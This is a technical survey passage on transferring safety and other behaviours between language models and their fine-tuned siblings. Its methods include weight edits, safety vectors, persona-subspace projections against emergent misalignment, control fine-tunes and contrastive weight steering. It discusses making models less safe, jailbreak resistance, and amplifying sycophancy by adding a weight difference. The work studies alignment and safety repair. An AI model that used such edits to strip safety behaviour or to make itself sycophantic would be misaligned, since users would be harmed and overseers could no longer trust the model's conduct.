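Removing a direction has an exact equivalent too, which *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) sets out. Let W be a matrix that writes h = Wz to the residual stream, and let d be a direction of length 1. Removing d from the output gives

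h − d(dᵀh) = Wz − ddᵀWz = (W − ddᵀW)z

so replacing W with W − ddᵀW does the same job. If d is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the edit sets the first row of W to zero. To keep d out of the residual stream altogether, the edit has to cover every matrix that writes to it, including the table that turns tokens into vectors.

Adding a constant vector has no such equivalent. The product Wz depends on z, so no change to W adds the same amount for every input. A bias term could hold the constant, but many language models have no biases in these matrices. *Steer2Edit* (2026) avoids the problem by making the addition depend on the input. It changes a component's matrix by

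ΔW = λ·ukᵀ

so that an input x adds λ(k·x)u to the output. The vector u points along the behaviour, k determines which inputs trigger the addition, and λ sets its strength. All three come from formulas, without any training, and a limit on the total strength divides the edit among the components.

### Solving for weights that produce the sibling's activations

A researcher who knows what activations certain neurons should have can solve for the weights that produce them. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) worked out a formula for a related problem in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. Chat models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Bengali, so the researchers edited the neurons associated with safety to make a request in another language activate them as its English version does. They took their target activations from the model they were editing and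 did not test targets from a sibling, but the mathematics is the same.

Let each row of X be the input to an MLP layer on one harmful prompt, and each column of W the incoming weights of one chosen neuron. The neurons then compute XW, before the nonlinear step that turns these values into activations. If Y contains the wanted values, the gap is D = Y − XW, and the edit Δ should make XΔ close to D. It should also have little effect on harmless inputs, which form the rows of a matrix H. The task is to minimise

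‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖HΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

where γ sets how strongly the formula protects harmless inputs and λ keeps the edit small. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

Xᵀ(XΔ − D) + γHᵀHΔ + λΔ = 0

Collecting the terms in Δ gives the solution:

Δ = (XᵀX + γHᵀH + λI)⁻¹XᵀD

Take one neuron with incoming weights (1, 0). On a harmful prompt its input is (1, 1), so it computes 1, while the sibling's neuron computes 3. The gap is 2. The smallest edit that closes it is (1, 1), which changes the weights to (2, 1). But on a harmless prompt with input (1, 0), the neuron's value would also rise from 1 to 2. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the formula takes the harmless prompt into account:

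- XᵀX + HᵀH has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).
- Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).
- XᵀD is (2, 2), so Δ is (0, 2).

The new weights are (1, 2). They give 3 on the harmful prompt and leave the harmless one at 1.

This works because the two inputs differ. If the harmless input were also (1, 1), any edit would change both values equally. With γ = 1 and a negligible λ, the best compromise would be to raise both from 1 to 2, which closes half the gap and causes an equal amount of interference. No choice of γ avoids this trade-off in a layer that receives the same input for both kinds of prompt.

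If Y came from a sibling, the least-squares edit would differ from a weight graft. A graft gives the neuron the sibling's weights but leaves it with the original's inputs. The least-squares edit fits weights to map the original's inputs to the sibling's values, so it can also make up for changes that tuning made earlier in the network. In the chain u → v → z, where v copies u, grafting v does nothing, but a least-squares edit could make v output 3 when it receives 1. v would then also output 3 on any harmless prompt where u equals 1. Editing several layers would require working from first to last and recording X again after each edit, because otherwise a later edit would correct a gap that an earlier one had already closed.

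Liang and colleagues tested their version on 313 harmful requests in each of several languages. The table shows how many answers a separate safety model marked as unsafe:

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 6 | 61 | 149 | 179 | 109 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, edited | 0 | 27 | 81 | 144 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 16 | 12 | 39 | 98 | 48 |
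| Qwen2.5-7B, edited | 3 | 5 | 9 | 60 | 24 |

The edit clearly helped, but many unsafe answers remained in Bengali, and the small Llama model's results in Hebrew got slightly worse. Scores on multilingual mathematics and general knowledge barely changed in these two models. MPO, a training method used for comparison, was more effective on the Qwen models, and applying both MPO and the edit usually gave the safest results.

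Without the data meant to preserve useful abilities on harmless inputs, the edit to Llama-3.2-1B was just as effective against harmful requests, but the model's mathematics score fell to 11.0%, compared with 18.4% after the full edit. The method also limits the rank of Δ so that a small set of examples cannot produce a complicated change. Ranks from 4 to 512 gave similar results, so the useful part of the edit seems to be simple.

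### Training only near the located components

Another way to write a patch into the weights is to train a small adapter close to the components that patch well. Asiaee derives a bound on how well this can work. Let R be a model's average loss on the task, so that lower is better. For a set of components S,

R(adapter) ≤ R(sibling) + L·(δ + ε)

Here δ is the *patching gap*, the average distance between the patched original's outputs and the sibling's. The *realisability gap* ε is the distance between the patched original's outputs and those of an adapter that can change only weights near S. L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the outputs. With δ = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and L = 1, the adapter's loss is at most 0.7 higher than the sibling's.

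The proof uses the patched model as an intermediate point. The distance from the adapter to the sibling is at most the distance from the adapter to the patched model plus the distance from the patched model to the sibling, and L converts distance into loss. Good localisation makes δ small, but ε depends on what the weights near S can produce.

The bound gives a guarantee in only one direction. If S patches badly, δ is large and the bound is weak, but an adapter there might still learn the task in a different way. The bound also applies to an adapter that exists in principle, which training on limited data may not find. Asiaee did not measure either gap. He suggests training adapters to reproduce the patched model's outputs, which would test the second gap more directly.

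What he did measure is the loss of his equal-sized adapters in Pythia-410M. Each covered a quarter, half or three quarters of the 24 layers, except for one type that covered all of them at a lower rank. The table shows the average loss on test questions, including two placements besides the patching-based and random ones:

| Where the adapter was placed | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
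| Layers chosen by patching scores | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.18 |
| Random layers | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.19 |
| Layers whose weights changed most in full tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.23 |
| All layers, at lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.30 |
| *Original model* | *2.173* | *4.527* | *9.73* |
| *Fully tuned sibling* | *1.051* | *0.714* | *1.35* |

Adapter placement made little difference compared with the gap between the original model and the sibling. On MMLU, the best adapter of every type closed more than 99% of the gap, and on PubMedQA the best adapters of every type did better than the sibling. On GSM8K, the best adapter of every type still left about 12% to 13% of the gap. Spreading the same number of weights over all layers worked best on this task, which fits the earlier finding that five components account for only a third of the gain.

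The design makes it hard to detect any advantage from localisation. Two sets of 18 layers out of 24 must share at least 12, so the largest adapters were in much the same places whatever the method. Much of the gain on the two easier tasks also came from learning to end the answer, which an adapter can probably learn almost anywhere. Still, the result is consistent with work on factual knowledge, cited by Asiaee, in which the layer that tracing identifies is not necessarily the best one to edit. It also fits findings that optimised edits at random heads can succeed.

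### Adding a safety vector

The edits so far use the sibling's activations, but the sibling can also supply a change in weights. This is most useful when the original has gained a skill and lost its safety. Adding the full weight difference would also remove the skill. One way to avoid this is to merge by component scores, as Sun and colleagues did. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, instead look for a weight change that affects only safety.

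They deliberately make a copy of an aligned chat model less safe by training it on 500 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then subtract the copy's weights from the chat model's weights to get a *safety vector*, δ_safe, which they apply to other models that were tuned from the same chat model and have become less safe.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this vector has two parts. One restores safety, and the other, the *general suppression component*, makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. To separate them, they run the chat model on 128 harmful requests with refusals as the answers and record the outputs of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the variation in these outputs. With the leading directions as the columns of U, the edit is

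new weights = task model's weights + α·UUᵀδ_safe

Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps only the part of the safety vector that writes along those directions. If the only direction were (1, 0), a change of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). The factor α sets the strength, and a measure of how much information the directions carry determines how many to keep in each matrix. (The full method also gives the leading directions extra weight.)

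An earlier method called RESTA adds the whole vector. The comparison was especially clear for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task learned | Measure | No repair | Whole vector | Projected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | accuracy | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| | harmful requests refused | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Sorting questions by topic | accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
| | harmful requests refused | 4% | 33% | 100% |
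| Answering medical questions | overlap with reference answers | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | harmful requests refused | 11% | 91% | 99% |

The whole vector did less harm to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where accuracy on news topics stayed at 92% and refusals reached 99%. The projection had a smaller advantage on this model.

In a second experiment, which is closer to using a sibling, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The training raised its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 87% to 98%, but lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68% to 20% and its score for following instructions from 82% to 35%. Adding only the projected part of the weight difference to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate with no loss on either test. Like Panigrahi and colleagues' small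 grafts, this edit avoided some of the sibling's faults.

The method finds directions without comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so nothing in the calculation makes the directions specific to safety. The evidence that they are comes from the benchmarks. Producing a harmful model also takes deliberate work, and the model then has to be kept secure.

### Does one safety correction fit every model?

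Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a stable subspace that different fine-tunes share. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained LoRA adapters for pretrained models in eight professional domains, such as medicine, law and chemistry. Each adapter had a counterpart trained on the same material plus safety data. Subtracting an adapter's weights from its counterpart's gives the correction that would make the adapter safe.

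If one correction suited every domain, these differences would point in similar directions. The researchers measured the similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Over 5,488 comparisons in Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine between the corrections for two domains was 0.028. For comparison, the cosine between an adapter and its own safe counterpart was 0.207.

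That scale is not quite comparable, because it comes from two adapters rather than two corrections. A correction is the difference between separately trained adapters, so it also contains random variation between the runs, which pushes the cosine between corrections towards zero. Retraining the same pair of adapters with different random seeds would show how low the cosine falls when the domain stays the same. Perpendicular weight changes can also have the same effect on behaviour, so a more direct test would add one domain's correction to another domain's adapter and count the refusals.

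The weight changes behind safety differed from one domain to the next, but Arazzi and colleagues found that their effect on the activations was much the same. They measured how far a prompt moves the model along its refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Repairing an adapter from outside the training set raised this value by 36.7 for harmful prompts and by 6.1 for ordinary questions in the adapter's domain.

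The researchers' own method is a network that learns to translate unsafe adapters into safe ones, so it can produce a different correction for each. Across seven models, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to 13%. Three methods that rely on a single safety subspace left the rate at 44% to 54% in the researchers' tests, though some of the base models were different. The network needs many pairs of unsafe and safe adapters to learn from for every base model, but repairing an adapter afterwards doesn't require a safe sibling. On 14 adapters that other people had published, it reduced the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent only from 49% to 35%.

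The two findings can both hold because the starting models differ. Zhou and colleagues used chat models that already refused harmful requests, and their correction restores something that every task model had inherited. Arazzi and colleagues deliberately used pretrained models without refusal training, so training had to create the behaviour from scratch in each safe adapter and could do so differently each time. A single safety vector is therefore more likely to work for repairing models fine-tuned from one aligned model than for making any fine-tuned model safe.

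### A projection that works on activations but not on weights

A direction that controls behaviour in the activations can also be the wrong one to use for editing the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the residual stream gave a small set of directions, called a persona subspace, before any harmful tuning.

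He then tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from the residual stream at three layers. None of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when he removed a random subspace of the same size. Adding the subspace to the untuned model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

Next, Nadaf applied the projection to the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight. This prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along the subspace. It made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, against 26.7% without the projection. This experiment does not exactly match the previous one, which trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix instead of two.

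The failure may come from changes in the input to the weights. A matrix W with input z contributes dᵀWz along a direction d. Even if changes to dᵀW are blocked, training can still change z by altering earlier layers in other directions, so the existing weights can write more along d than before. Removing d from the activations stops the signal whatever its origin.

The obvious edits after training did no better. Nadaf subtracted the persona part from the weight difference of three published misaligned models, but that part was only 0.3% of the difference's size, and misalignment did not fall. He also removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but injecting the persona directions then brought the misalignment back at the same strength as in the unedited model. Removing the subspace from a misaligned model's activations, without changing its weights, eliminated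 36% of the misalignment.

Even the successful projection would not suit someone who wants to keep what the original model learned. Tuning the model under this projection reduced its score for giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on from 0.90 to 0. The lost skill was harmful, so the experiment cannot show whether a useful one would have survived.

Nadaf's failed weight edits all took their directions from the activation subspace. The actual weight changes of the misaligned models were concentrated elsewhere, in directions that the three models shared. Preventing training from changing the weights along these shared directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than the same restriction on random directions did, but it also weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. He has not yet tried editing the shared directions in a finished model.

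## When does the comparison pick up changes other than the intended one?

Patching activations, grafting weights and subtracting weights all measure the effects of every training change that the chosen inputs and score reveal. If a sibling refuses harmful requests and also writes shorter answers, components that shorten answers can rank high in a search for those that cause refusal. Copying them into the original model would shorten its answers, whether or not it makes the model safer.

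### The parts of a difference

The difference between two models has three parts. The *intended change* is the behaviour that the editor wants to transfer. A *confounded change* came with it because the training data contained both, as when the safe answers in a data set are also the short ones. *Incidental drift* is everything else that training altered, including the effects of chance, such as the order of the examples. For the activation of component m,

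Δₘ = Δₘ(intended) + Δₘ(confounded) + Δₘ(drift)

In Asiaee's approximation, patching m changes the score by about the slope gₘ times Δₘ, so the gain is a sum of three products. Suppose component A gains 0.1 from the intended change and 0.9 from a confounded one, while component B gains 0.6, all from the intended change. A ranks higher, although B contributes six times as much to the intended behaviour.

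Localisation isolates the intended change if the other two products are close to zero for every component. This happens when the score does not respond to the other changes or when the sibling does not have them. A carefully designed score can be enough to rank components correctly, but not to make a clean edit, because copying a component also copies the changes that the score ignores. The sibling's design therefore matters even when the score is good.

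The split is an idealisation, since the parts can interact and what counts as intended depends on the editor. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), a model tuned on curated example answers wrote longer responses than the baseline on 79% of prompts, and a version that also had preference tuning did so on 89%. The paper argues that some of the extra length was part of the goal, because the baseline's short answers often lacked necessary context, but it could not rule out that people also preferred the longer answers for their length.

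### A gain that was mostly about stopping

Asiaee's experiments on Pythia-410M let us quantify these parts. On MMLU, fine-tuning raised his log-probability score, averaged over the correct letter and the end marker, by 3.82 nats. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The end marker accounted for 89% of the increase, which leaves only about 0.42 nats for the letter.

His published figures can be converted into typical probabilities (geometric means over the test questions):

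| MMLU | Original | Sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter | 10% | 24% |
| Probability of stopping after the letter | 0.1% | over 99.6% |
| Accuracy when choosing among the four letters | 22.7% | 23.9% |

Even the improvement on the letter came from the sibling learning to answer with one of the four letters, not from a gain in knowledge. The original gave much of its probability to words that were not among the options, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over the four letters gives the correct one 25%.

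On the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, the sibling learned how often each label occurred in its training data, where about 93% of the answers were "yes". It answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 54.1%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 54.0%. The training frequencies were also a poor guide to the test set. The sibling's average loss on the answer word was 2.70 nats, while a constant prediction that matched the test set's label frequencies would have had a loss of 0.93.

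The comparison correctly located five components that recovered over 90% of the gain on both data sets, but the change it located was in stopping, format and label frequency. An editor who wanted to transfer medical knowledge would have seen high recovery on fresh test questions even though there was no such knowledge to transfer. The larger Pythia-1.4B had the same problem, with 55% of its gain on the end marker.

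Longer answers reduce the end marker's share of the gain but don't remove the confound. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the marker accounted for only 6% of the gain. The sibling solved just 3.5% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the original, but it had learned to mark its final answer with the data set's "####" sign. It did this in 97% of its solutions, while the original never did.

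Asiaee also ranked the components by how much they raised accuracy, a stricter score that helps only if the questions are suitable. On MMLU, this ranking was unrelated to the one based on log-probability, as expected when there is no real accuracy gain to locate. On PubMedQA, the two rankings were moderately correlated (0.66 to 0.73). But "yes" was the correct answer to 92–93% of the questions used for ranking, so accuracy there also measured a shift towards "yes". A set with equal numbers of each answer would have separated knowledge from label frequency.

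Part of the gain on PubMedQA also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Asiaee rephrased the instructions and reordered the fields, the gain fell from 9.5 to 6.9 nats, and the new ranking of components correlated at 0.71 with the old one. On GSM8K the gain stayed the same and the correlation was 0.99. The PubMedQA sibling had learned something about one template, much as the models of Loos and Eberle carried part of their tuned behaviour at fixed template tokens. Ranking components under several wordings would help exclude such effects.

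### What arrives with alignment training

Asiaee's models were small and learned little, but larger models also change in several ways at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 9B's chat version with a variant trained further with SimPO, a preference-tuning method related to DPO. Features for safety increased by 32.8%, those for multilingual ability by 43.8% and those for following instructions by 151.7%. Features for the model's references to itself fell by 44.1%, and those for managing hallucinations by 68.5%. Crosscoders can misjudge which features belong to one model, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. Still, using this variant as a sibling for safety would mean comparing models that differ in at least four other ways.

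Length is the most familiar confound, because people tend to prefer longer answers and preference tuning rewards what they prefer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, the tuned models wrote longer responses, and their advantage in users' ratings shrank substantially after an adjustment for length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities. A sibling tuned on such preferences might differ from the original model more in the length of its answers than in how sound its advice is.

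A change in length can look like a change in safety. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tuned a Qwen model to write short, plain Korean answers instead of long lists. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then asked the model about investments and counted how often it included the warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as the warning that investors may lose their principal. The rate fell from 27.6% to 6.1%, even though the training data had nothing to do with these warnings.

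Han tested how much of this was due to length by telling both models to write answers of a set length. At 100 or 200 characters, the two models included warnings about equally often. At 400 and 800 characters, the tuned model was 3 to 5 percentage points behind. Shorter answers are therefore enough to produce most of the original gap of about 22 points, although this doesn't prove that tuning caused the gap in the same way. Han also could not confirm afterwards that the intended model had produced each set of investment answers. A researcher who compared the two models on these questions without fixing the length would probably find components that control how much the model writes.

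Han also tuned the short-answer model further, with DPO, to avoid social stereotypes. The test questions left out the information needed to answer them, so the correct response was that the answer is unknown. Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535 out of 8,139, which looks like a large reduction in bias. But 827 of the original 1,397 became "unknown", and only 10 became the opposite, counter-stereotyped answer. Han separates the two possible causes with an identity. If A is the share of questions the model answers and L the share of those answers that are stereotyped, then the overall rate of stereotyped answers is S = A·L, and between models 0 and 1 it changes by

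ΔS = L₀·ΔA + A₁·ΔL

From the untuned model to the DPO-tuned one, the first term was −9.6 percentage points and the second was +0.4, so the whole improvement came from answering less often. Declining to answer was the goal, and accuracy on questions with enough information hardly changed. But patching scored by the number of stereotyped answers would locate the tendency to decline rather than the associations behind the stereotypes. The second term doesn't measure those associations reliably either, because the two models answered different questions.

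The same round of DPO also caused visible incidental drift, which neither its purpose nor its topic explains. On prompts unrelated to safety, the share of Korean answers containing foreign script rose from 4.9% to 20.7%, and fragments of simplified Chinese accounted for the increase. An edit that copied the whole weight difference would presumably make the edited model produce more of these fragments too. Similarly, part of Zhou and colleagues' safety vectors made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

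Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can also change its safety. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, use the term *side-effect misalignment* for a change in alignment that was not part of the objective in the fine-tuning data. They downloaded 213 fine-tunes of two chat models, compared each with its source model on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and labelled each category as safer, riskier or largely unchanged. The most common label, apparently "largely unchanged", applied to 44% to 65% of test cases, so safety had shifted in the other 35% to 56%. Some of these shifts may have been intended.

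### Neurons that serve two behaviours

Even if training changed only the intended behaviour, the components that carry it may also serve another, as the overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons shows. To measure the conflict, Chen and colleagues tuned one copy of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, then copied the activations of the roughly 15,000 shared neurons from one copy to the other. The table shows the change in a cost score, where lower means safer, and in a helpfulness score:

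| Model | Activations copied | Cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | helpful copy into safe copy | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | safe copy into helpful copy | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | helpful copy into safe copy | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | safe copy into helpful copy | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | helpful copy into safe copy | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | safe copy into helpful copy | −8.3 | −2.9 |

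The trade was uneven. In Mistral, the safe activations lowered the cost by 11.9 while reducing helpfulness by only 1.1.

The overlap between the safety and helpfulness rankings does not seem to consist only of neurons that change in any kind of preference tuning. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search in Llama-2-7B with data on reasoning and on extracting information from text, the resulting rankings were much less similar to the safety ranking than the helpfulness ranking was. But the safety and helpfulness data both come largely from conversations, so a shared change in tone could explain part of the overlap.

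The conflict may also be sharper in these models than in others. Because (IA)³ scales each neuron by the same factor on every input, it cannot make a neuron more active on harmful requests and less active on harmless ones. Full fine-tuning can in principle do that, and so can an edit such as Liang and colleagues' least-squares edit. Knowing which neurons matter is therefore not enough to design the edit, because the right activation depends on the prompt.

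### Traces of a narrow data set

Many experiments with siblings use models tuned on a single subject, such as bad medical advice. This kind of training leaves an unusually strong mark. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly tuned models, including some trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. They ran each model and its untuned parent on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training data, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens.

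The average difference still revealed the subject of the training. The researchers added a multiple of it to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice. When they asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. They also gave such results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the tuned model had learned, allowing it to send five prompts to both models. GPT-5 identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

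The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can lower its loss by representing finance all the time. To test this, they took the average difference δ and replaced only the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along it:

h̃ = P·h_untuned + (I − P)·h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

This made predictions on the training data worse in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as the explanation implies. The third model's predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

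The average difference between a model trained to give bad medical advice and the model it was trained from may mostly represent the topic of medicine or the format of the training answers. Removing that direction could make the model less inclined to talk about health without making its advice more accurate. The August 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no control model, so it cannot rule out this explanation for the direction it found.

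Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind, and tuning on a somewhat broader domain left a weaker one. The trace from narrow tuning was also strong enough to show up when the researchers compared a narrowly tuned chat model with its pretrained ancestor, even though that difference includes all the chat training. Localisation methods that work well on narrow siblings may therefore rely on a signal that is much weaker in the aligned models people use.

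Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the problem, but the model may then learn the intended lesson less well. With 40,000 examples of invented facts, adding 4,000 pieces of ordinary web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the smallest addition but also learned the invented facts less well, while the effect on two other models was milder. Training on fewer examples involved a similar trade-off. The mixture therefore needs tuning so that the constant trace is weak but the sibling still shows the behaviour.

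### Siblings matched on everything but the behaviour

Mixed-in text does not help with a feature that accompanies the behaviour in every relevant example. For that, the researcher needs a *control fine-tune*, a model tuned in the same way on data that lack the behaviour. If the confounded change is the same in both models, comparing them removes it:

(intended + confounded + drift₁) − (confounded + drift₂) = intended + (drift₁ − drift₂)

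The copy of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tuned on correct answers was such a control, as was Nief and colleagues' task model.

Han shows how much a control can change an estimate. The controls for the short-answer model used the same 519 prompts and the same training procedure, with different target answers. The table gives the change in how often the models answered the ambiguous social questions, compared with the untuned model, in percentage points:

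| Answers used in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the short style | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Long, as first generated | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Long answers cut to the short length | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Short answers that keep expressions of doubt | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Compared with the untuned model, the short style seems to have had almost no effect, and two of its three runs showed no statistically significant change. But the control, which was trained on these prompts with the long answers, had a rate 1.5 points lower than the untuned model. Compared with that control, the short style raised the rate by 2.3 points, a difference that was clear in all nine pairings of runs.

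The other two controls were supposed to show which feature of the style was responsible, but neither did. Shortening the training answers by cutting off everything after the opening also reduced the share with a clarifying question from 34% to 9%, and the share with an expression of doubt from 52% to 24%. The models trained on these answers still didn't write short ones. The short answers that kept expressions of doubt ended on a question much more often than the other short answers (15% against 3%), and results varied too much across the three runs to support any conclusion. Changing one feature of natural text almost always changes others, so the features a matched data set is supposed to hold constant need to be measured.

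### When the control changes the behaviour too

The subtraction above also assumes that the control fine-tune leaves the intended behaviour alone. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, provide a case where it does not. They generated about 18,000 documents that illustrate the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, and as many that illustrate a handbook on careful work with no content about values. The two collections had similar lengths and formats. The researchers trained a rank-4 adapter on each, from the same starting values, and subtracted one from the other:

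ΔW = B_C·A_C − B_K·A_K

C stands for the constitution and K for the control. The difference between them is an adapter of rank at most 8 that can be added to the model at any strength. A corresponding version acts on activations.

In Qwen3.5-4B, constitution training alone raised resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the control increased that gain to about 30. Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the larger gain to removing features that both collections share, such as register and format. But the control adapter itself made the model easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

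If control training makes a model more compliant, subtracting its effect makes the model refuse more. If constitution training raises a refusal score by 10 and control training lowers it by 5, the difference between the two changes raises it by 15, assuming the effects add up. Some of the added protection may therefore come from reversing the control's effect rather than from isolating the constitution's more cleanly. The difference also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, about as much as steering along a simple refusal direction did. Detecting this problem requires comparing the control with the untuned model, as Lowet and Kurzeja did. A control with no effect on refusal would be better, but may be hard to find, since even harmless fine-tuning often weakens safety.

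Some researchers avoid training a control and subtract the change that tuning caused on neutral prompts. A constant format change or topic trace appears on those prompts too, so it cancels. The weakness of this approach is apparent from the algebra in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). Let Δ_task be the average activation change on prompts that bring out the behaviour, Δ_neutral the change on neutral prompts, and δ the difference between the two kinds of prompt in the untuned model. Comparing the tuned model's activations on the two kinds of prompt gives

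v = Δ_task − Δ_neutral + δ

Subtracting Δ_neutral is harmless if the behaviour appears only on task prompts. If it also affects neutral prompts, the subtraction removes part of what the researcher is looking for. For example, if a behaviour adds 5 units along some direction on task prompts and 3 on neutral ones, only 2 remain. One of the paper's models had this problem, and taking the neutral activations from the untuned model recovered the signal. Emergent misalignment also spreads to neutral prompts, so subtracting the neutral change is poorly suited to studying it. The term δ accounts for the difference in topic between the two kinds of prompt, which exists before any tuning.

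### What repetition can and cannot remove

Using a control leaves the drift of two training runs in the result. Averaging over runs with different random seeds reduces this drift. If its random part is independent from run to run, averaging K runs divides that part's typical size by √K, so four runs halve it. Averaging doesn't remove changes that the training data cause in every run, including the confounded change. The 95% overlap between the safety neurons from five seeds is therefore good evidence that they weren't picked out by chance, but the overlap would be just as high if the neurons controlled an apologetic tone that all the safe answers shared.

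Removing that tone would take several data sets that teach the same behaviour in different ways. If safe answers are long in one set and short in another, averaging tends to cancel the length changes and keep the behaviour. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies the same idea to individual examples. Because a single example also reflects its own wording and topic, the method uses many prompts, each with one answer that contains the concept and one that doesn't. It computes how each pair would change the model, scales these changes to equal size so that no pair dominates, and averages them. Averaging weakens features that vary from pair to pair, but it doesn't remove a feature that always accompanies the concept.

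The corrections may have little in common. The weight corrections of Arazzi and colleagues were nearly perpendicular, so averaging them could remove most of each correction along with the confounds. This is less of a concern for activation corrections, which resembled each other.

### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

*Contrastive weight steering*, the method of *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, replaces the neutral control with a model trained to do the opposite. Suppose the unwanted behaviour is sycophancy. The researcher tunes one copy of the original on a small set of sycophantic answers and another on a small set of answers with the opposite quality. Let θ₀ be the original's weights, b the change that produces sycophancy, c the changes that both data sets cause, and n₊ and n₋ the drift in each run:

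θ₊ = θ₀ + b + c + n₊

θ₋ = θ₀ − b + c + n₋

Subtracting one weight difference from the other gives

w = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = 2b + (n₊ − n₋)

The shared changes c cancel, whether they concern topic, format or length. The edited model has weights θ₀ − k·w, and setting k = ½ subtracts b. To make the model more sycophantic, the researcher would add k·w instead.

For example, suppose three weights affect sycophancy, format and something irrelevant, respectively. If the two weight differences are (3, 2, 0.4) and (−3, 2, −0.2), subtracting the second from the first gives w = (6, 0, 0.6). Half of w is (3, 0, 0.3), which keeps the change in sycophancy but not the change in format.

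Comparing two opposite fine-tunes makes the intended change easier to distinguish from drift than comparing one fine-tune with a neutral control. If the drift in the two runs is independent and equally large, subtracting one run from the other leaves drift √2 times as large as in a single run. With a neutral control, the intended change stays the same size, so it stands out less than in a single fine-tune. With opposite fine-tunes, it doubles, so it stands out √2 times as much as in a single fine-tune. Starting both runs from the same adapter values and using the same order of examples should help further, because any drift they share cancels.

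Confounds that differ between the two data sets do not cancel. If the sycophantic answers are long and the others short, the length changes have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds them up, as it does for the behaviour. In the example, format changes of 2 and −1 instead of 2 and 2 would leave 3 in w. The pairs therefore need to match in length and tone as carefully as the data for a control fine-tune.

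The equations also assume that the second data set produces exactly −b. The opposite of flattering a user could be honest disagreement or contradicting everything the user says. In the second case, w runs from contrariness to flattery, and subtracting too much of it would give a model that disagrees with correct statements. Finally, the cancellation happens in the weights, and a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so a change that cancels in the equations may still interact with b after the edit.

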